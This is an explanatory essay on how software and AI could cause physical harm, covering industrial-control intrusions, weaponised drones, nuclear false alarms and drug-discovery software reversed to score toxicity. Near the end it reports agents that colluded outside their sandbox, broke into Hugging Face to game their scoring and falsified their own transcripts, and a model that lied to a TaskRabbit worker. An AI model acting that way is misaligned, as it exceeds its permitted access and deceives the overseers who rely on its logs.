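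Insiders already have much of this knowledge. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio and a laptop to interfere with the system's pumping stations. He released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways, and a court sent him to prison.

Disrupting a plant takes less knowledge than destroying it, because the operators' screens usually have labels. In April 2025 intruders used a weak password to reach the controls of a small dam at Bremanger in Norway and opened a valve fully. An extra 500 litres or so a second flowed out for about four hours before anyone noticed. The riverbed could carry far more than that, and nobody was hurt. Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The same access at a dam above a campsite could have been much more dangerous.

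The 2021 incident at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, often cited as a near miss, may not have been an attack. An operator reported seeing the cursor move by itself and raise the dose of a caustic treatment chemical more than a hundredfold. He reversed the change at once. Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes and that other checks would have caught the change. In 2023 a former city manager said an employee had probably caused the incident by mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. The case is poor evidence that hackers have tried to poison a town, though it is still useful for judging the safeguards.

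In a larger attack on 29 December 2025, intruders hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's national cybersecurity team reported that the intruders damaged control equipment and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating and the heat stayed on. A heating failure in midwinter could have endangered people within days, especially the elderly.

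### Are AI tools reducing the need for expertise?

Industrial plants' controllers may be becoming easier to break into. In December 2026, researchers at Limes Security disclosed a flaw in CODESYS Control, software that many manufacturers build into their industrial controllers. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reports that an attacker needs network access to the controller's programming interface, but no password. The researchers demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, including on a Schneider Electric controller. Thirteen of the 26 affected products have a fix, and the rest should get one this month. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw.

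More than 10 million controllers work with CODESYS, but that figure is not a count of controllers with the flaw. One of the affected products is for safety functions, though nobody has shown that the flaw could defeat a safety function in a working plant. A flaw like this could give an intruder write access to PLCs in many factories, but the intruder would not learn from it what any of them control.

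Attackers also use AI tools to break in. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. The bureau called these "SI-enabled campaigns", as quoted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a presidential order requires agencies to use for ordinary AI. Since August, attackers had also used one tool, ARTEX, against organisations in sectors including energy, healthcare and manufacturing.

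The FBI did not name any victims or say how many there were. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the AI tools automate the work from first scouting a network to stealing data, while people still choose the targets. In CISA's assessment, attackers use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more organisations at once. In several attacks that Microsoft investigated, a group using ARTEX gained high-level access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

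None of this amounts to physical damage, and damaging a power company's turbines is much harder than stealing its files. But the stolen files could include wiring diagrams, controller programs and maintenance manuals, which an outsider needs to understand a plant. A capable AI model could probably explain these to someone without an engineering degree and help them write commands for the equipment. This help would reduce the need for specialists more than the need for information about the particular site.

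AI is less likely to remove the need for testing. Drawings go out of date, worn valves do not behave as the manual describes, and staff make undocumented changes. An attacker who relies on an AI model's account of a plant may trip a safety system, as the Triton attackers did despite their preparation. This hinders a precise attack more than a crude one, because someone who only wants to shut a plant down may not care how it happens.

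### If machines stopped supplying food, fuel and heat

In reply to Munroe, Appel quoted an online commenter who expected people to kill each other for food if farm machinery stopped, and to riot "in short order" if gas, electricity or petrol supplies stopped.

The danger depends on how long a service is down compared with how long reserves last. The UN's food agency puts world cereal stocks at roughly 30% of a year's consumption, or more than three and a half months' supply, so a stoppage of a few days on farms would not starve a country. However, stocks vary widely between countries, and people cannot eat grain that nobody can mill or deliver. A missed planting season would also do damage that a quick repair could not undo.

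Distribution is more fragile, since shops hold only a few days' stock of many foods. In June 2025 a cyberattack forced United Natural Foods, a large American grocery wholesaler, to shut down some of its systems. Shelves emptied at some Whole Foods shops, and the company took weeks to recover fully, but customers could buy food elsewhere. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline closed the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for five days after a ransomware attack on its business computers. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because of panic buying. Drivers queued and a few fought, but there were no riots.

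Each of these attacks stopped one company, so they are not evidence of what would happen if every supplier failed at once. The commenter's scenario is hypothetical because it assumes an attacker could cause this and keep the suppliers shut down while engineers tried to restart the machines by hand.

The most plausible way to kill many people by cutting off a utility is a power outage in very cold weather. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds from the cold. The outage wasn't caused by a cyberattack, and some of the victims had not lost power, but the figures give a rough idea of how many people a long blackout could kill.

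In January 2024 someone interfered with the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, and cut off heating and hot water to more than 600 apartment buildings for almost two days in below-freezing weather. No deaths were reported.

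## What do weaponised commercial drones show?

People have already turned large numbers of one kind of commercial robot, the quadcopter, into weapons. A quadcopter is a small aircraft with four propellers that, as sold, can hover in place in a breeze and send live video to its pilot. Fighters own the quadcopters they fit with explosives, so they don't have to hack them.

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that once held much of Iraq and Syria, was the first armed group to use weaponised commercial drones often. One of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq in October 2016. General Raymond Thomas, who then led US special operations forces, later said that at one point in the battle for Mosul, 70 drones had been in the air within 24 hours and the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped. There is no reliable casualty total for that campaign.

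Mexican crime groups took up the idea a few years later. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks with explosive drones in 2020 and 260 in 2023 up to August. A year later it acknowledged that such drones had killed some of its soldiers. Residents of the worst-affected areas have described attacks as far more frequent than the ministry's count.

The best figures come from Ukraine, where United Nations human rights monitors verify each civilian casualty. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, attributes 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Most of the attacks involved first-person-view (FPV) drones, which hobbyists used for racing and which show the pilot the view from the drone's camera. According to *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), short-range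 drones killed 226 civilians in 2024 and 577 in 2025, nearly a quarter of the civilian deaths the mission verified that year. *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in June 2026 than in any earlier month of the war. In October they killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026*.

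These totals include harm from both shop-bought drones and drones that workshops built for the war, largely from commercial parts. The UN does not separate the two. The totals leave out soldiers, who are the main targets, so they are a minimum for the harm done. They are also little help in estimating how often a drone attack succeeds.

### What came with the drone and what people added

| Condition for direct harm | What an ordinary camera drone provides | What people added |
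|---|---|---|
| Enough force | Enough to cut or bruise someone, occasionally worse | Explosives |
| A person within reach | Flight over walls, rivers and locked gates | Crews who carry the drones close to the front |
| Write access | The owner already has it | Usually nothing |
| Aim | A camera and steady flight | A pilot, usually one for each drone |
| No safeguard in the way | Software limits on where it may fly | Altered software, or drones without the limits |

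Flying lets drones reach people, which most ground robots fail to do. Their range is still modest. *Deadly Drones* gives a battery life of around an hour and an operating distance of about 30 kilometres from the pilot, up from about 10 kilometres a year earlier.

The camera makes aiming much easier, but only if a person is watching the video. Men made up a larger share of the casualties from drones than from artillery or aerial bombs, and the UN mission suggests that operators may have assumed the men they saw were soldiers. The mission also documented attacks on ambulances, buses and people working in their gardens. A clear picture did not protect these people because the pilot chose whether to attack them.

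Many of these drones destroy themselves when they attack, so an army needs a constant supply of new ones. Ukraine's defence ministry bought thousands of FPV drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. By 2025 the country's factories could make 4.5 million a year. A war on this scale takes factories, trucks and many trained pilots, and a hacker would gain none of these by rewriting a drone's software.

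Manufacturers' software limits have done little to stop people from using commercial drones as weapons. In 2017 DJI, the largest maker of camera drones, added most of Iraq and Syria to the no-fly zones stored in its drones, but owners could skip the update or alter the software.

### A drone with only its software changed

Munroe's supposition allows only new programming, so the fair test is a drone with nothing attached. A 900-gram camera drone flying at 20 metres per second has 180 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice as much as the small humanoid walking at 2 metres per second. One gram of TNT releases about 4,200 joules almost instantly, over 20 times the drone's energy. Without explosives, the drone is about as dangerous as a hard object thrown at someone, though it also has spinning blades.

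Unarmed drones have seriously injured people in accidents. In 2015, an English toddler lost an eye to the propeller of a neighbour's drone after the drone hit a tree. At a Christmas display in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, drones collided and fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest so hard that he needed heart surgery. Investigators' preliminary findings pointed to mistakes in setting the show's position and loading its flight data. The Orlando case is close to what Munroe imagined, because ordinary, unarmed drones appear to have followed the wrong data.

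A drone hitting an aircraft could be worse. In January 2025 a small drone hit a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The plane landed safely but was out of service for several days at the height of the fires.

Outsiders can sometimes hack into other people's drones, too. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and their colleagues reported 16 flaws in DJI drones, some of which would have let an attacker crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed the flaws before the researchers published them. Injuring someone with a hijacked, unmodified drone is therefore a capability threat for vulnerable models, though deaths would probably be rare.

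Drone shows are a special case because one system controls many drones near a crowd. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that shows with more than 3,000 centrally controlled drones were becoming routine. Someone who took over such a system could injure many people at once, but nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can take one over, and organisers normally keep the audience at a distance.

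The drone wars therefore support Munroe's supposition less than they first appear to. They show that a mass-produced robot can find and reach people. But unlike a car, the drones lacked the force to harm people until someone modified the hardware, as the attackers did with Hezbollah's pagers.

### The Slaughterbots dispute

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, a company unveils palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill the people they are programmed to find. Unknown attackers then use them against politicians and students. The drones in the film were computer-generated.

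In an interview by Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said the weapon would take good engineering but no research breakthroughs, and he guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce it in under two years. He thought it would be easier to build than a self-driving car because it would not have to be nearly as reliable. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he dates the arrival of all the component technologies to 2015.

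His main concern was scale. He told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who do the job better, but one with tens of thousands cannot find enough pilots and needs drones that choose and attack targets by themselves. Once drones can do that, the number of victims depends mostly on how many the attacker can buy.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He answered in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calling the film effective propaganda and very much science fiction. He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputed:

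- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought something as simple as chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. But he conceded that nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already too common.

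Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces at length. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production, and that the US Air Force had released 103 tiny unarmed drones from fighter jets in a single test. They doubted that anyone would quickly develop cheap defences for whole cities, noting that British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective by the end of the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. They also estimated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of such weapons if a black market sold them.

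The argument depends heavily on that last condition, which assumes the mass production and leakage that Scharre doubted. The Blitz is also a selective example. By the late summer of 1944, after only a few months of practice, British defences were shooting down most of the V-1 flying bombs aimed at London.

A simple formula shows where the two sides differ:

number of people hit = drones launched × share that get past defences × share that find a target

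Russell and his co-authors expected autonomy to let the first number grow almost without limit. Scharre expected governments to restrict the first number and defences to reduce the second. In a final reply, CNAS (2018), he wrote that the remaining disagreement was as much about politics, sociology and how institutions react as about engineering.

### How the predictions have held up

Russell was largely right about the technology. With many drones in Ukraine, a pilot now chooses the target and software steers the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukraine also uses small swarms that coordinate their own movements under a single pilot, according to the newsletter article *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. A Ukrainian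 officer said that a person sets the target and the drones do the rest.

Unlike in the film, people still decide in advance what these swarms may attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone might have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's control, but the panel did not confirm any deaths, and experts still dispute the case. There is no public record of anyone using large numbers of drones that pick out individuals by their faces.

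Mass production has gone further than Scharre expected. Russell told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that the obstacle was making the weapons in quantity. Ukraine and Russia have overcome that obstacle for piloted drones, and both now make small, lethal ones by the million. But Scharre was right about their purpose, since armies use them mainly one at a time against soldiers and vehicles, not to wipe out a city's population. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, has published an argument for classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because of their potential harm and because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The 577 civilian deaths in 2025 are appalling, but they came from a year of fighting between two large armies, so piloted drones at least do not yet belong in that class.

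Scharre has since moved some way towards Russell's view of scale. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that 10,000 drones at the front need about 10,000 people to fly them. With autonomy, one person could launch a hundred, and the software would cost almost nothing to copy. He expects this to help weaker forces most. After a software update, an army might need far fewer pilots for the drones it already has, but those drones would need a suitable onboard computer, which many of the cheapest ones lack.

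Defences against drones save lives, but attackers have adapted to each of them. Ukrainians have hung nets, similar to chicken wire, over roads near the front, and both armies jam radio signals and send up drones to ram other drones. Jamming, however, does not affect drones controlled through a thin optical fibre. Short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in June 2026 than in any previous month, so cheap protection for whole districts probably does not exist. Countermeasures do exist, as Scharre said, but Russell was right that they would not be good enough for most civilians near a front line.

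Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up best, since no terrorist group is known to have launched hundreds of drones at once, let alone thousands. In his final reply, he noted that a non-state group had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and he predicted more such attacks. More have followed, and some have been very deadly. In October 2023, a drone attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killed 89 people, according to the country's health ministry. No group claimed responsibility.

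In the most ambitious covert drone attack so far, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks hidden deep inside Russia in June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that the drones destroyed at least 13 planes. Each drone had its own pilot. If a wartime intelligence service needed that long to launch 117 drones, a terrorist group would struggle to launch 10,000. An autonomous massacre like the one in the film is still hypothetical, though it now depends less on new technology than on whether someone with enough drones and skill attempts it.

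### Could someone turn a military drone on its owner?

Armed military drones need no added explosives, so they fit Munroe's supposition better than any quadcopter does. Munroe assumed that these drones would have limited fuel and missiles, and that many of them would be on the ground.

For large drones, this is still a good argument. The American MQ-9 Reaper can stay up for about a day when lightly loaded and can carry up to eight missiles, but it needs a ground crew to refuel and rearm it. Suppose an air force has 200 such drones, a quarter are in the air when hostile software takes over, and each has four missiles left:

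200 × 0.25 × 4 = 200 missiles

Those numbers are invented. An attack with 200 missiles could kill a great many people, but it would end within a day or so unless the crews under attack kept reloading the aircraft.

Each small drone has even tighter limits, with an hour of battery life and often a single explosive. Ukraine and Russia have overcome this by replacing drones as they are used up. Munroe's limits therefore apply to machines that have turned against everyone, including their suppliers, but not to machines that people keep supplied.

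No public record shows that anyone has hijacked an armed military drone and fired its weapons at its owner's side. Several incidents come part of the way:

- In 2009 American officials discovered that Iraqi militants had been watching unencrypted video from US drones. The militants could not control the aircraft.
- In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed to have fooled its navigation system, while US officials blamed a malfunction. The drone carried no weapons, and Iran copied it.
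- Russia says that it took control of six of the 13 drones sent against its forces in Syria in 2018. It brought them down and did not send them back.
- Ukrainian forces have used false satellite signals to divert Russian long-range attack drones, some of which have flown into Belarus, Russia's ally.

The last of these comes closest, because the drones were armed and ended up over territory friendly to their owner. But the Ukrainians fed the drones false position data and did not gain write access, so they had only rough control over where the drones came down. To hit a chosen target on the owner's side, an attacker would need either much more precise deception or a way into the command link, which armed forces normally encrypt. The public record is less reassuring than it is for cars, because an air force that lost control of an armed drone would have good reason not to announce it.

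## How could an AI system with no body cause physical harm?

An AI system that runs only on a server has no motor, pump or valve of its own, so it can injure people only through an intermediary. The intermediary could be a connected machine that the system hacks, a person who acts on its output, or a laboratory or supplier that makes something it has designed.

| Intermediary | What has to happen | Where it is most likely to fail |
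|---|---|---|
| Connected machine | The system gets write access and sends a command that an actuator obeys | Getting from an ordinary computer to a dangerous movement |
| Person | Someone receives false information or bad advice and acts on it | The person checks with another source first |
| Laboratory or supplier | Someone turns a design into a real substance and exposes people to it | Making the substance |

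Software without AI needs the same intermediaries. Some of the most dangerous known cases of computers misleading people happened decades before modern AI, in systems that warn of a nuclear attack.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

Munroe supposed that every computer in the nuclear chain of command would be hostile, and he expected some people who received false orders to obey them. Nobody has tested whether they would, but American and Soviet computers have several times given false warnings of attack.

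On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers had reported that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

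The false warning then spread because the rest of the system worked properly. The computers automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memo to President Jimmy Carter held by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

The alarms of June 1980 had a simpler cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD's computers regularly sent out messages reporting that 000 missiles had been launched. On 3 June the chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so the reported number became 2 and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The same thing happened three days later. Harold Brown, the defence secretary,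 told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call in the middle of the night warning of 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call that raised the number to 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning him when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* puts them in June 1980.

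The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on, and he had no authority to launch anything, although Gizmodo describes his response as a decision not to launch a counter-attack, based on a "funny feeling". He also had reason to doubt the warning, since a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

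### Would the same checks stop an attacker?

In 1979 and 1980, staff checked each warning against data from radars and satellites that did not share the computer's fault. Fairly calm relations with Moscow in November 1979 also helped, because they made people at the warning centre sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

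A second source is useful only if the attacker has not corrupted it too. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of falsifying the satellite data and the same chance with the radar data. The chance of falsifying both is one in a hundred if the two systems are completely separate, but it could be one in ten if both pass through a single computer that the attacker controls. In Munroe's scenario, there is no check at all.

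Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disagreed, arguing that the same errors could have had much worse results during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. His objection is even stronger for a deliberate attack, because an attacker can wait for a crisis, unlike a faulty chip, which fails at random. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought that planning to launch while an attack was still under way had weakened the older requirement to confirm the attack first.

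Faking a launch order would be harder than faking a warning of attack. American launch crews check an order against codes they hold separately, so a message on a screen is not enough. A false warning needs no codes, because it would work by persuading the president to give a genuine order. Even so, this threat is hypothetical, because nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can corrupt one nuclear power's warning systems, let alone several independent ones at the right moment.

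The number of people who have to be convinced also matters. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for use if an attack killed its leaders. If contact with them was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would send firing orders to the missiles. Blair was uneasy that it left so much to automation and so few people.

### What governments have promised

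AI now helps produce the information that commanders see. The head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, including analyzing large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) cites this statement as a cause for concern. However, the Pentagon is not rushing to use AI in nuclear operations themselves, which *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes as "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

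Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have publicly supported human control. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements:

| Country | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
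| China | Humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times, whatever the use of AI (2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions (2022, jointly with Britain and the United States) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
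| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges every nuclear-armed country to endorse it |

No treaty enforces these political statements. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments readily disavow letting an algorithm launch a weapon but have not formally committed to renouncing it. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, according to the text published by the United Nations. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against despite their own statements, as did Israel and North Korea, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

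The 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for human control of weapons on 4 December 2026, but all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted their conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The United States and China made a little more progress in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree* (2026) by the American network ABC News.

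A promise to keep a human in the loop does not prevent the kind of deception Munroe described. Under the Pentagon's definition, a person is in the loop if a weapon needs that person to select and authorise its target. Someone who authorises a strike because of a false display still counts as being in the loop. The American, British and French wording at least covers the information behind a decision, but the joint statement by the United States and China covers only the decision.

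Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, is particularly worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. He wants nuclear-armed countries to move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation, which would also give people more time to discover that a warning was false. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that leaders at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question it, and have time to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to guarantee, because a missile may arrive within half an hour.

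### Drug-discovery software with its scoring reversed

The clearest example of AI software repurposed for harm comes from medical research. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats had asked the company how someone might misuse its technology, which its researchers had barely considered before.

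The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally adds points for predicted useful effects on the body and subtracts points for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed it to add points for predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known ones.

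This is very close to what Munroe imagined, because the researchers changed the software's goal without any advance in technology. But they produced only a list of molecules, made none of them, and did not publish the details.

The software proposed 40,000 molecules in six hours, far faster than anyone could make them. A chemist who needed a week to make and test each one would take about 770 years to test them all. An attacker would need only one that worked, but the toxicity scores are estimates and may be wrong. The software also did not establish whether anyone could make a given molecule or whether it would stay stable in storage.

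An attacker would then need a laboratory, ingredients that governments often control, and enough skill to avoid harming themselves. Suppliers may question or report a suspicious order, though Urbina and his colleagues warned that oversight of companies that make chemicals for customers was patchy. Finally, the attacker would have to produce a substantial quantity and expose people to it.

Terrorists have had plenty of toxic molecules to choose from. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on crowded trains in the Tokyo subway. The cult had a lot of money, its own production plant and trained chemists. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the cult had hoped to kill many more. It had problems with production that a longer list of candidate molecules would not have solved.

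### Can newer AI help with the laboratory work?

General AI models may be more useful to an attacker than Urbina's software because they can explain techniques and help diagnose failed experiments. In 2024, researchers at RAND reported that teams planning an imaginary biological attack produced no better plans with a chatbot than with the internet alone. But in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored most expert virologists on a written test about practical laboratory problems. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would give a novice serious help.

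An AI model that answers biology questions well does not necessarily help a novice do the work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American research organisation, had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. It randomly assigned them to work with or without AI models, and everyone could use the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The AI group did slightly better at four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

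The trial is the best public evidence that hands-on skill is still an obstacle, but the models it tested are now more than a year old, and today's are considerably better. An AI model may also give much more help to a trained scientist who is missing one piece of knowledge, which the trial could not measure because its participants were beginners.

Designs from specialised AI software sometimes work. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute in California reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. That is an impressive success rate for such a new method, but finding out which designs worked took an expert team with a good laboratory.

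Many companies that make DNA for customers screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is another barrier. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The researchers did not make any of the proteins. Before publishing, they helped the software's developers improve it, but it still missed about 3% of the designs judged most likely to work.

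There is no public record of anyone making a chemical or biological weapon that an AI system designed, so the threat remains hypothetical. Several of its conditions are getting easier to meet, and progress in laboratory automation could weaken the obstacle that the Active Site trial found. For now, such an attack is most likely to fail when somebody tries to make the substance.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

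An AI system that takes over a connected machine does not need anyone to believe it or make anything for it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed that AI can break into another company's computers without a person choosing the target.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on its servers. People had thought that only one or two agents were involved, according to the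 Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Many of these agents had been given impossible problems by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automated scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part anyway. Nothing suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone.

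OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Axios (2026) concludes in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

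The agents also falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and his colleagues found small false changes in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scoring, not people. But operators of power stations and robot fleets also rely on logs to find out what their machines have done, so an intruder that can falsify logs could delay the discovery of an attack.

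Human attackers are using AI more as well. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

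This is good evidence that write access is becoming easier to get. An attacker who can run hundreds of agents can try to break into far more companies, and many robot makers and carmakers have left flaws that a patient intruder could find. If the agents had broken into servers that a company uses to send commands to its fleet, they might have been able to move the machines.

This is weak evidence about physical harm, because Hugging Face's servers do not run pumps or brakes and the British warning was about computer intrusions. AI agents have gained write access without human direction, but write access is only one of the five conditions for direct harm. An agent inside a power station's network would still need to understand how the plant works, just as a human attacker would.

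### When people follow a chatbot's advice

An AI system with no body can cause physical harm by getting a person to act for it. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Researchers had helped it to contact the worker. That job was harmless, and most people would refuse one that was obviously violent, but they might not realise that a small task, such as collecting a parcel, was part of a harmful plan.

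Some people have been harmed by following a chatbot's advice about their own health. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut down on table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with a different chemical for three months and poisoned himself. He became paranoid, hallucinated, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversations with ChatGPT, so they could not tell exactly what advice he received.

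Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

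No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations. Proving that a conversation with a chatbot caused a death will be difficult, as it was for the prosecutors in Düsseldorf. Some of the people involved may already have been seriously ill, and a record of the conversation can't show what someone would have done without it.

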